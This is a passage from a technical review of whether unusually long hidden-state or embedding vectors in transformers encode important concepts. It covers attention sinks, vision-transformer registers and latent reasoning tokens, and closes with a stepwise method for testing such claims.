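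The experiment replaces only the massive coordinates, so the rest of the hidden state could still hold some content, although normalisation makes that content very faint. A rare but important use of the variation also might not be reflected in perplexity. But neither possibility would support the idea that the vector's length encodes a concept, because the massive coordinates supply nearly all the length.

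Other ways of removing the long states can be just as destructive. When Wang and colleagues removed the component that triggers the explosion in LLaMA2-7B, the model wrote random text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues found that losing the sink from memory is also damaging. When they let a model keep only the most recent tokens, perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four of those first tokens brought it back down.

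### Models trained without them

A model that already has very long hidden states may depend on them, but training can produce equally good models without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They trained all but one of the models in the table on 100 billion tokens.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest coordinate |
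|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss counted only from about the 1,000th token on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Adjustable gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

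The size of the largest coordinate has little to do with how well these models predict text. It is over 200 times larger in the model trained only on late positions than in the one with gated heads, yet both have a perplexity of 10.1. Weight decay and training length also affect the size of this coordinate, just as they affect the length of an embedding.

Long states and attention sinks can also occur separately. Extra normalisation shrinks the largest coordinate to about a seventh of its size, but almost as many heads have a sink. Counting the loss only on late positions removes most of the sinks, but the largest coordinate grows tenfold.

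*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a gate to each attention head's output removes sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate scales down the head's output depending on the current hidden state, so the head no longer needs a sink to keep its output small. Gates that didn't depend on the context left most of the sinks in place. Putting the gate on the value vectors instead removed the massive activations but left the sinks.

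If heads use sinks as a constant, a model could be given that constant directly, but this earlier remedy has had more mixed results. Sun, Chen and colleagues added one learned key and one learned value to each attention head of a small GPT-2, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss in performance. Owen and colleagues reproduced the disappearance in GPT-2, but their model did worse on other tests. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the largest coordinate rose from 1,416 to 1,512 with the same change. Keeping the variance of the weights small during training reduced that coordinate to 235, and average accuracy on other tests rose from 50.3% to 52.5%.

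Trained models may also do slightly better with weaker sinks. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates that the normalisation layer amplifies most, before they reached the attention heads. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks.

### Sinks that mark a passage

The constant explains the first token better than it explains sinks at later positions, which depend on the text. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that these later sinks label groups of tokens. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, two sinks each drew attention from a different group of later tokens. The head added a similar vector to every token in a group, and the two groups were still distinguishable many layers later.

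They also prove that a two-layer model can use such a label to average only the numbers that come after a separator in a list. For "3, 8, separator, 4, 6", the answer is 5. The model gives the separator a very large value in one coordinate and zero in the coordinate that holds the numbers. In the first layer, every later number attends to the separator and copies the large value. The second layer then averages only the numbers that carry this value. The result gets closer to the exact average as the value grows.

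In this example, an extreme coordinate carries information about the input, namely which numbers come after the separator, so it supports the original claim better than the first token does. But this information is about how the text is divided, and the separator's vector would be just as long whatever the numbers meant.

The evidence that large models depend on these labels is weaker. Zhang, Khan and Papyan compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with several methods. The method that preserved the sinks also preserved more of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. With another method, the compressed model didn't improve when given more examples. The methods differ in other ways, so the loss of the sinks may not explain these results.

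### Long patch vectors in vision transformers

The best evidence that a very long hidden state can be rich in information comes from vision transformers such as DINOv2, which process patches of an image much as language models process tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that most final patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model had lengths below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. The long ones were mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

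To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one patch vector from each image, chosen at random from either the long vectors or the ordinary ones. They also tested the class token, an extra vector that the model uses to summarise the whole image.

| What the classifier had to predict | Ordinary patch | Long patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
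| The patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Object in the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

A long vector from a patch of empty sky could thus be used to identify the type of aircraft elsewhere in the picture, while an ordinary patch vector usually couldn't. The long vectors held less information about their own patches. Using them to predict a patch's position or reconstruct its pixels gave less accurate results. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image.

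This partly supports the claim, because the very long vectors do hold much more information about the image. But that information describes neither the patch nor a single concept. Length also doesn't show that the patch itself is important, since the long vectors in the aircraft example are on the sky rather than the aircraft.

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added *registers*, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. When they trained DINOv2 with registers, the long patch vectors disappeared and the model classified images slightly better. A method for locating objects without labels improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset, because it relies on patch vectors that describe their own patches.

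Sun, Chen and colleagues questioned whether registers store information about the image. They replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. In the largest model, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and in three smaller ones it changed by at most 0.2 points. They concluded that registers are constants, like the massive activations in language models.

The two findings are compatible. A classifier can detect information in a vector even if the model doesn't use it, and the replacement experiment tested only one task. It also tested registers, rather than the long patches in models without registers. Registers can carry useful information when a model is designed to use them that way. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for example, uses them to pass information between images and finds them useful in other applications.

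*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons. After training, it moves these neurons' output into an extra token, with results comparable to those of trained registers. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) notes that larger models may need measures beyond registers to keep information about the whole image out of the background patches.

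Even among registers, the longest vectors aren't necessarily the most informative. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested how well each register in image-generating models predicted what the image showed. Accuracy was about 90% for some registers and about 2% for others, and the longest registers had the lowest accuracy.

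## Latent reasoning tokens that move away from the vocabulary

A latent token doesn't have to correspond to a word, so it can lie anywhere in the space. The most direct evidence is against treating a token far from every word as a thought that words can't express. In the failed run that *SIM-CoT* reports, the latent tokens that had drifted away from the vocabulary had also lost much of the information they needed.

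### Feeding a hidden state back in

Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, whereas ordinary written reasoning feeds back the input embedding of the chosen token. A marker after the question starts this latent phase, and another marker ends it. The model then writes its answer as ordinary text.

Hao and colleagues start from a model trained on worked solutions and gradually replace the written steps with latent tokens, starting with the first step. In arithmetic, each step becomes two latent tokens. The loss counts only the text after the latent tokens, so training rewards them for helping to predict that text and doesn't directly set their length or position. GPT-2 trained this way solved 34.1% of GSM8k, a set of school math problems, compared with 16.5% when trained to answer directly and 42.9% when trained to write out its reasoning.

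*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on two tasks at once. As a teacher, the model writes out its reasoning steps, and as a student it uses six latent tokens instead. At the token just before the answer, an extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer. Hidden states vary greatly in norm between layers, so the researchers divide each layer's values by the teacher's standard deviation. GPT-2 reached 43.7% accuracy with this method, compared with the 44.1% they measured for written reasoning.

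The two methods treat length differently. Coconut takes the hidden state after the final normalisation layer. This layer first gives every vector of *n* coordinates the same length, √*n*, which is 27.7 in the smallest GPT-2. It then applies learned scaling factors, and in GPT-2 a learned shift, which make vectors in some directions longer than vectors in others. A Coconut token's length therefore depends only on its direction.

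CODI passes the hidden state through a small two-layer network and then another normalisation layer. Removing this projection lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 43.7% to 42.5%, so a model can learn to use latent tokens without it.

### Longer than words, and somewhere else

Even after normalisation, a hidden state can be much longer than a word's embedding. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, reports that the last-layer hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B have an average length of about 45, while its input embeddings average about 3. The model's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, and √2,048 is 45.3, so the length of the hidden states may reflect the normalisation layer more than their content.

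The first layer normalises its input, which removes this extra length, but the length remains in the residual stream, so the same update changes a latent token's direction less than an ordinary embedding's. For example, an update of length 3 at right angles to the vector turns an embedding of length 3 by 45 degrees, but turns a latent token of length 45 by less than 4 degrees.

Shrinking the latent token would fix its length but not its direction. The final hidden state has to match the output embedding of the next token, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that a token's input and output embeddings are nearly at right angles in untied models. A hidden state that strongly predicts "June" may therefore point in a very different direction from the input embedding of "June". *SkillMem* (2026) describes a correction used by LatentMAS, a method for latent reasoning with several cooperating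 models. LatentMAS multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that maps each token's output embedding as closely as possible to its input embedding.

Deng and colleagues suggest that this mismatch makes Coconut unstable because pretraining fitted the early layers, including their normalisation, only to token embeddings. Liu and colleagues, who blend hidden states with averages of embeddings, compared average accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems, and their results fit this explanation.

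| Model | Weights | Written reasoning | Coconut | Blended latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | tied | 29.9% | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | tied | 50.5% | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | untied | 61.7% | 41.5% | 70.3% |

Coconut did much worse in the untied 8B model than in the 3B model, even though the 8B model is the largest. Removing the blending step lowered the score by 8.0 points in the 3B model and 23.5 points in the 8B model. The table can't isolate the effect of tying, because model size also changes and the best 8B version had an added adapter. But *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that latent reasoning works better with tied weights.

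A latent token can be far from the vocabulary merely because it is a hidden state, so its distance is informative only when compared with that of other latent tokens.

### The collapse at five latents

*SIM-CoT* makes that comparison. It trained Coconut on about 385,000 arithmetic problems whose solutions consist of short equations, and increased the number of latents during training. The paper counts two vectors, which together stand for one reasoning step, as one latent. Accuracy generally improved from one latent to four. With five, training sometimes collapsed, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, below the 19.1% that GPT-2 reaches when it learns to answer without any reasoning.

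The researchers measured the average distance between pairs of latent vectors and the average distance from the latent vectors to the *vocabulary centre*, the centroid of the token embeddings. The last column of the table gives the approximate angle between two latent vectors as seen from the vocabulary centre, calculated from these averages as if all distances of each kind were equal.

| Run | Distance between latents | Distance from vocabulary centre | Angle |
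|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 20.30 | 36.20 | 33° |
| 2 latents | 23.46 | 28.82 | 48° |
| 4 latents | 27.56 | 27.83 | 59° |
| 5 latents, working | 28.34 | 28.34 | 60° |
| 5 latents, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 | 6° |
| 5 latents, with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 | 67° |

The best comparison is between the two ordinary runs that both used five latents. In the failed run, the vectors lay 39% farther from the vocabulary centre than in the working run, but only about a seventh as far from one another. More than 99% of their squared distance from the centre came from a displacement they all shared, compared with somewhat over half in the working run. Judged by distance from the centre, the failed run's vectors look the most distinctive, even though they differ very little from one another.

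The latent vectors in the failed run had also lost content. The researchers multiplied each latent vector by the output matrix, as if to produce a word, and looked at the eight highest-scoring tokens. In working runs, these included both numbers and operators such as + and −. In the failed run, they were nearly all numbers. Without the operator, the model can't compute the next result, because 3 and 5 could give 8, 15 or −2.

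So latents held less content when they were farther from the vocabulary, and more when they were farther from each other. The link with distance between latents is more convincing, because identical vectors cannot hold different steps. The link with distance from the vocabulary is weaker than the failed run suggests, because the run with one latent worked even though its vectors were 36.20 from the centre, closer to the failed run's 39.39 than to any of the others. A threshold on this distance that caught the failure would therefore have only a narrow margin.

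All these figures are correlations from one training method on one kind of problem. Nobody tested whether moving the failed vectors back towards the vocabulary would restore accuracy. Applying the same shift to all of them would probably help little on its own, because they would remain just as similar to one another.

The paper also measures distance from the vocabulary centre rather than the origin, though this probably matters little here. If the model was GPT-2, which the paper uses for its other experiments on the number of latents, the centre is only about 2 from the origin. Each vector's norm then differs from its distance to the centre by at most about 2, so the failed latents are also farther from the origin. The two measures could disagree in a model whose vocabulary centre is farther from the origin.

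The extra distance also doesn't necessarily mean that the failed vectors were simply scaled up. If these runs kept Coconut's final normalisation, the distance must come from a change in direction towards coordinates with larger scaling factors, or from a change in the normalisation layer's parameters.

### Supervising each step

The authors of the paper blame the collapse on weak supervision, because Coconut's loss never specifies which latent should hold which step. Their remedy adds a second language model, the decoder, during training. The decoder receives a single latent as a prefix and learns to write out the corresponding step. If *z*ₖ is the latent for step *k*, the added loss is

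*L*(step) = −Σₖ log *p*(text of step *k* | *z*ₖ).

The gradient passes through the decoder into the latent and the main model. If all the latents were identical, the decoder could not generate a different step from each, so this loss penalises the failure shown in the table. The researchers discard the decoder after training, so the model runs as fast as before.

| Model and method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
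|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The decoder helped Coconut far more than CODI, which already learns from a written solution through its teacher. With the decoder, training also stayed stable at eight latents, or sixteen vectors. But the decoder has to suit the model. For Llama 3.2 1B with CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, while decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%.

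How a latent is supervised also seems to matter. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, every latent had to predict the correct item identifier directly through the output layer. This requirement, combined with raw hidden states as inputs, made training diverge within the first epoch. SIM-CoT's decoder instead takes the latent as an input, which leaves the latent freer to take any form the main model can use.

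### Beyond the convex hull

*Beyond Tokens* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defends a claim closer to the original one. It argues that hidden states typically lie outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of their weighted averages. If so, a method that feeds only such averages back into the model would lose some of the information in the hidden state.

Their method, DyLaR, needs no training. It starts with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token. Call this average *c*₀ and the hidden state *h*. The remainder, *h* − *c*₀, goes through the output layer to give new probabilities and a second average, *c*₁. Subtracting *c*₁ from the remainder and repeating the process gives *c*₂. The next input is

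*c*₀ + Σₖ *β*ₖ *c*ₖ / (1 + exp(−2‖*c*ₖ‖)), with *β*ₖ = 3*e*^(−*k*).

The formula uses the length of *c*ₖ as a proxy for how informative it is, and Lv and colleagues support this by citing earlier research on word and sentence vectors. Length has only a limited effect, because the fraction multiplying *β*ₖ rises from 50% at length 0 to 73% at length 0.5 and 98% at length 2. The paper's ablations remove whole modules but never this term alone, so the results don't show that weighting by length helps.

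DyLaR switches to latent tokens only when the model is uncertain about the next word. Compared with written reasoning, it raised average accuracy on four sets of knowledge questions from 48.2% to 53.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.3% to 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gains on science and mathematics were about 2 points. The paper also compares different kinds of latent input for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Input during latent steps | MATH500 | TriviaQA |
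|---|---|---|
| None, written reasoning only | 68.00% | 28.35% |
| Raw hidden state | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average of embeddings | 68.34% | 29.63% |
| DyLaR | 70.40% | 36.14% |

The 2-point difference between the last two rows on MATH500 is small for a test with 500 problems. The difference on TriviaQA is larger and harder to dismiss, so the additional averages seem to help.

It is much less clear that latent reasoning tokens help by leaving the hull. Lv and colleagues are almost certainly right that hidden states lie outside it, but length alone can put them there. A hidden state of length 45 can't be a mixture of embeddings with lengths around 3, so it lies outside the hull whatever it encodes. And when an untrained model received the raw hidden state, which should contain the whole thought, it answered nothing correctly.

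DyLaR's formula allows a better test. Its weights add up to between about 1.75 and 2.5, so the input is roughly twice as long as a weighted average of the same embeddings. Lv and colleagues also tried dividing the weights by their total, which keeps the vector inside the hull. For a given hidden state, the two versions of the input point in the same direction and differ only in length. The version inside the hull was slightly less accurate but more stable. Lv and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the limited range of meanings inside the hull. However, the first layer's normalised input is practically the same for both versions, so the extra length can matter only through the residual stream.

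Liu and colleagues instead move latent tokens toward the vocabulary. They prove that if a fraction *α* of their blend comes from the hidden state, the blend is at most *α* times as far from the hull as the hidden state was. Removing this step caused large losses, which suggests that closeness to the vocabulary helps the model process its own latent tokens. Despite this difference, both papers combine an average of embeddings with further information from the hidden state, and both methods outperform the average alone.

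### Are latent tokens necessary?

An outlying latent token can't be important to an answer if the model gives the same answer without it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether models need their latent tokens by ending the latent phase early. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with six latent tokens each. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, two sets of logic puzzles about category membership, the models rarely needed any of these tokens. Models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers settled. On arithmetic, the latent models did need some of their tokens.

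This is a problem for Coconut because its most striking result was on ProsQA, where it reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues had themselves already found that accuracy on ProsQA was still 95.5% when they kept the gradual training schedule but left out the latent tokens. On GSM8k, the same change lowered accuracy from 34.1% to 21.6%. Aswal and colleagues' deletion experiments showed the same contrast between graph search and arithmetic.

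Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the latent models' advantage on logic puzzles to training, because models that learn to answer directly never see the worked solutions that latent models learn from. So they trained each model to answer in three ways (directly, with written steps and with latent tokens), using the same data for all three. On the logic puzzles, Coconut's latent mode did no better than its direct mode, and CODI's latent and direct modes were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

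Hao and colleagues had proposed that a single latent token can hold several possible next steps at once, letting the model search them in parallel. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for this in three kinds of model. Their fine-tuned Coconut model scored 99.0% on ProsQA with latent tokens and 96.6% without. At every latent step, its highest-scoring entity was already the final answer, whereas a model with written reasoning moved through the intermediate entities first. The Coconut model had apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from one latent step to the next.

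Weighted averages of embeddings did no better. In the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, the weights had an average entropy of 0.18, about the same as a 95/5 split between two tokens. Replacing the average with the embedding of its most likely token left the hidden states almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

Only models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several options. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent tokens and 13.8% without them. A twelve-layer model scored 61.6% with them and 63.0% without them, so it did not depend on its latent tokens.

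Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured entropy, KL divergence and cosine similarity, but not vector length. If a latent token did hold several options as an average of their embeddings, it would tend to be shorter than those embeddings. For example, if vectors of length 3 are all at right angles to each other, the average of two has a length of 2.1 and the average of four has a length of 1.5. Among latent tokens built this way, one closer to the origin could therefore hold more options.

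### Reading the steps

Where latent tokens are necessary, they often contain recognisable reasoning. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's latent tokens through the output layer and looked for the intermediate results of problems the model had answered correctly. They found the expected results among the five highest-scoring tokens in 97.1% of cases for problems with one intermediate step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three.

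Dilgren and Wiegreffe set a stricter test, which required a complete solution with each number appearing before the result that depends on it. They searched the ten highest-scoring tokens at every latent position. One problem was to find the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and Coconut's latent tokens yielded 30, then 40, then 70. They recovered a correct solution in up to 65–93% of the cases that the models answered correctly, and less often when the answer was wrong.

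These tests can't detect a latent token's length. Doubling it doubles every score, so the ten highest-scoring tokens and their order stay the same. The decoded content therefore comes from the vectors' directions.

Decoding a value from a latent token also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Experiments on a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B provide some evidence that it does. The test problems had three steps, as when a team of 3 recruits 5 people and each member then recruits 2 more. The third latent token held the first intermediate result (8 in this example), and the fifth held the second (16). When researchers replaced these tokens with averages from other problems, accuracy fell only if those problems had a different intermediate result. Inserting a different second result also made the model give the answer implied by that result more often than inserting a random vector did.

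CODI may learn more than the decoded numbers. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the kinds of results and operators they had decoded, and it scored 35.7%, compared with CODI's 43.7%. They conclude that CODI learns something richer from its teacher, which could be additional content in the latent tokens or a better way of processing the question.

### Changing direction while length stays fixed

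Chang and colleagues edited latent tokens in two experiments, preserving the vector's length in both. In one, they rotated an early latent token towards a direction that favoured a particular answer. In the other, they moved it a small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer.

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
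| Rotate towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Step along the gradient | 24.1% |

Nearly nine in ten answers stayed the same with every latent token removed, although Chang and colleagues describe the early ones as critical. The targeted edits had a larger effect because the researchers designed them to change the answer. These edits show that a latent token's direction can control the output, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

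The edits can't show whether length matters, because they hold it constant. Chang and colleagues also report an "energy" that falls steadily along the chain of latent tokens, but they trained this separate function to fall at each step, and it doesn't measure length. Zhang and colleagues did measure length during reasoning, but in the hidden states of models that reason in ordinary text.

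## How to test whether an outlying vector encodes a key concept

Suppose a researcher ranks a language model's 50,000 input embeddings by length and finds " therefore", " proof" and " equation" near the top. The model solves mathematics problems well and has separate input and output matrices. The researcher concludes that a long embedding marks a concept the model needs for mathematical reasoning. This example is invented but resembles one of Finke's explanations for the longest embeddings in gpt-oss. Seven steps can test this conclusion, starting with those that take the least effort.

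### 1. State the claim before looking

The researcher has to specify the kind of vector, the layer and the reference point for distance. This report considers input embeddings, which come before the first layer. The origin is a reasonable reference point because normalisation uses directions measured from it, but the researcher should also report distances from the centroid.

The test needs a definition of "important" that doesn't involve vector length. For a claim about mathematics, importance could be how much the model's loss on answers to mathematics problems rises when the token's embedding is replaced with an average one. The rise should be averaged per occurrence, because replacing a more common token can raise the total loss more even if each occurrence matters less. For a claim about general knowledge, the researcher could use Cho and colleagues' measure of how far a word shifts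 a model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

A definition also guards against measuring one thing and claiming another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who shows that a classifier can read a concept from a network's activations, then claims that the network computes the concept. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses involved many tests with no correction for the number of tests, so some brain regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A researcher who tries 50 tokens, 30 layers and three definitions of importance runs 4,500 tests, and about 225 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

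### 2. Compare with vectors that encode nothing

Some vector is always the longest, so the researcher needs a *null model*, a comparison that contains no concepts by construction. The simplest is a set of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The covariance describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction, and it strongly affects the length of the longest vector. Among 50,000 random vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, a typical vector has a length of 64 and the longest about 67. If one direction instead has as much variance as all the others together, the typical length rises only to about 77, but the longest vector has a length of about 285.

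The covariance estimate should exclude the vectors being tested. Otherwise a few very long ones would widen the null distribution until they no longer looked like outliers. If the real embeddings still have longer outliers than the null, they don't follow a normal distribution. This is only weak evidence that the outliers encode key concepts, because word frequency alone could produce the same result.

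Patterns that also appear in an untrained model don't depend on learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, and the feature scored well if the description predicted where else it was active. In many settings, features from transformers with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models.

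Heap and colleagues tried two kinds of random model. One was the model before training, and the other replaced each trained weight matrix with random values that had the same mean and variance. The second kind resembled the trained model more closely. It is also the better null model for claims about vector length, because the scale of the weights affects how quickly hidden states grow.

A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input, so beating chance is too easy a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a classifier that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with random weights. The paper also suggests rotating all the vectors at random as a null. A rotation keeps every length and every angle between vectors, so it can't test a claim about norms. But it destroys the vectors' alignment with the output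 matrix, so it is a good null for the decoding in step 5.

### 3. Control for frequency, position and token type

Suppose that importance has a correlation of 0.5 with norm in the invented example. That looks like good evidence, but norm has a correlation of 0.8 with log frequency, and importance has one of 0.6. The *partial correlation* is what remains after subtracting from both quantities whatever a straight-line fit on frequency predicts:

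(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04.

Frequency therefore accounts for nearly all of the link between vector length and importance. With 1,000 tokens, the standard error would be about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.04 is hard to tell from zero. Vector length would still help someone guess which tokens matter, but token frequency would be a better guide.

The formula can also remove too little of frequency's effect. It assumes straight-line relationships, but in several models norms rise with frequency and then fall. It also assumes accurate token counts, which outsiders rarely have. If the estimated frequencies correlated at only 0.9 with the true ones, and the errors were random, the two correlations with frequency would fall to 0.72 and 0.54. These errors alone would raise the partial correlation from 0.04 to 0.19.

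Matching avoids the assumption of a linear relationship. The researcher matches each token that has a long vector with several others of the same type that occur about equally often. For example, the researcher should not match a whole word that begins with a space to a fragment like "ocode", or an English word to a Telugu token.

Hidden states also need to come from the same layer and from comparable positions. Otherwise attention sinks will rank highest by norm whatever the text is about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a strict control for position. It trains *probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a hidden state, to predict success or failure. It then trains new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Shuffling keeps each position's success rate, so a probe that relies only on position does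 equally well on true and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the true labels, with an average AUC gain of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

If the partial correlation stayed near 0.04 after matching, we would drop the claim about " therefore" at this step. The remaining steps are for claims that pass it.

### 4. Test whether the vector is distinct

After subtracting the centroid, the researcher computes each long vector's cosine similarity with every other vector and lists its nearest neighbours. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's nearest neighbour among 50,000 other random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.07, so if " therefore" has a cosine of 0.6 with " thus" and " hence", it belongs to a recognisable group. If all the long vectors have high cosines with one another, they probably share one large component that accounts for more of their length than anything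 specific to each word.

Centring doesn't always remove a component that hidden states share. Suppose two states each extend 100 units in the same direction and 10 units in separate, perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity is 0.99. If every state has the shared component, subtracting the centroid removes it, but if only a few do, most of it stays. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions can dominate cosine similarity in this way. The researcher should repeat the comparison after removing the direction of greatest variance, or after rescaling each coordinate to the same variance.

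A vector with no close neighbours is distinct but not necessarily meaningful, because an unused token's vector would be just as isolated if it still pointed in its random starting direction.

### 5. Decode the vector, and have raters judge it blind

Three tools can help interpret a hidden state. The *logit lens* applies the model's final normalisation layer and output matrix to it, as if it were the last hidden state, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The *tuned lens* does the same after applying a correction learned separately for each layer. A probe tests the hidden state for one chosen property. Both lenses normalise the vector, so neither can measure its length.

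The result can depend on which lens is used. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, the logit lens mostly lists tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent, while the tuned lens mostly lists frequent ones. The logit lens probably lists rare tokens because it decodes early layers badly and most of the vocabulary is rare. A researcher who used only the logit lens might mistake a list of unusual words for a sign of a specialised concept.

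The result also depends on which vectors are used for comparison. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) decoded vectors that represent image patches inside a language model. A judge found a description that fitted the image for 24% of patches with the logit lens, 32% with the nearest input embeddings, and 68% with hidden states from about three million image captions.

A vector can also strongly influence a model when its top tokens are incoherent, so an incoherent list doesn't show that the vector is unimportant. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built a vector for each of 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, from the average difference between hidden states with and without worked examples. Adding the vector to the hidden states made six models perform many of the tasks. Some vectors produced over 90% accuracy even though their own top tokens were incoherent.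 In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens did not reveal the answer in any layer of the unsteered model. The tuned lens hardly helped, and a small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of those ten cases.

Probes have the opposite weakness, because a flexible classifier can find a pattern in almost anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's. The difference is the first probe's *selectivity*. In Nadaf's experiments, this check ruled out six apparent successes on a task about object colours, where the probe had only learned which colours were common. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applied the check to latent tokens in models that reason about images. Selectivity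 was under 10 percentage points at the position where the model feeds latent tokens back in, compared with over 25 at another position.

Random labels are the minimum control for a probe. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains a classifier on short letter sequences from the text, without access to the model. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the hidden states may add no information beyond the wording. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using the strongest such classifier possible, and notes that a failed probe is only weak evidence that information is absent.

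The most direct probing test of a claim about length is to train separate probes on the full vector, its direction and its length. When Vardhan and Teja did this for parts of speech in Pythia-410M, the accuracies were 82.3%, 81.6% and 29.7%, with chance at 16.7%. So length carried a little information about part of speech, but almost all of that information was also in the direction. They also found a correlation of 0.142 between a hidden state's length and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The correlation is highly statistically significant, but it explains only about 2% of the variation, and differences in position or word type could easily produce it.

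People can see themes in unrelated words, so raters should judge the decoded lists without knowing which vectors they came from. The researcher should mix the lists for, say, 40 long vectors with those for 40 matched ordinary ones and ask several raters whether each list has a clear theme. If they find one in 28 of the lists from long vectors and 27 of the others, the test gives little evidence that long vectors are more likely to encode concepts. A language model can do the rating if the researcher first checks its judgements against people's. Krojer and colleagues compared their model's ratings with 1,020 human judgements and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

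Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a similar baseline for latent tokens. They searched the decoded tokens for the problem's correct solution and for solutions to five randomly chosen problems with the same number of steps. If the random solutions had turned up as often as the correct one, the search would have been too lenient. They also changed the numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded steps changed as predicted. An interpretation that someone has merely read into a list of tokens is unlikely to pass this check, because it must correctly predict a new case.

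### 6. Change length and direction separately

Only an intervention can show whether the model uses a vector's length. Vardhan and Teja give formulas that move a vector *h* the same distance *δ* in either way. Multiplying *h* by

1 + *δ*/‖*h*‖ or 1 − *δ*/‖*h*‖

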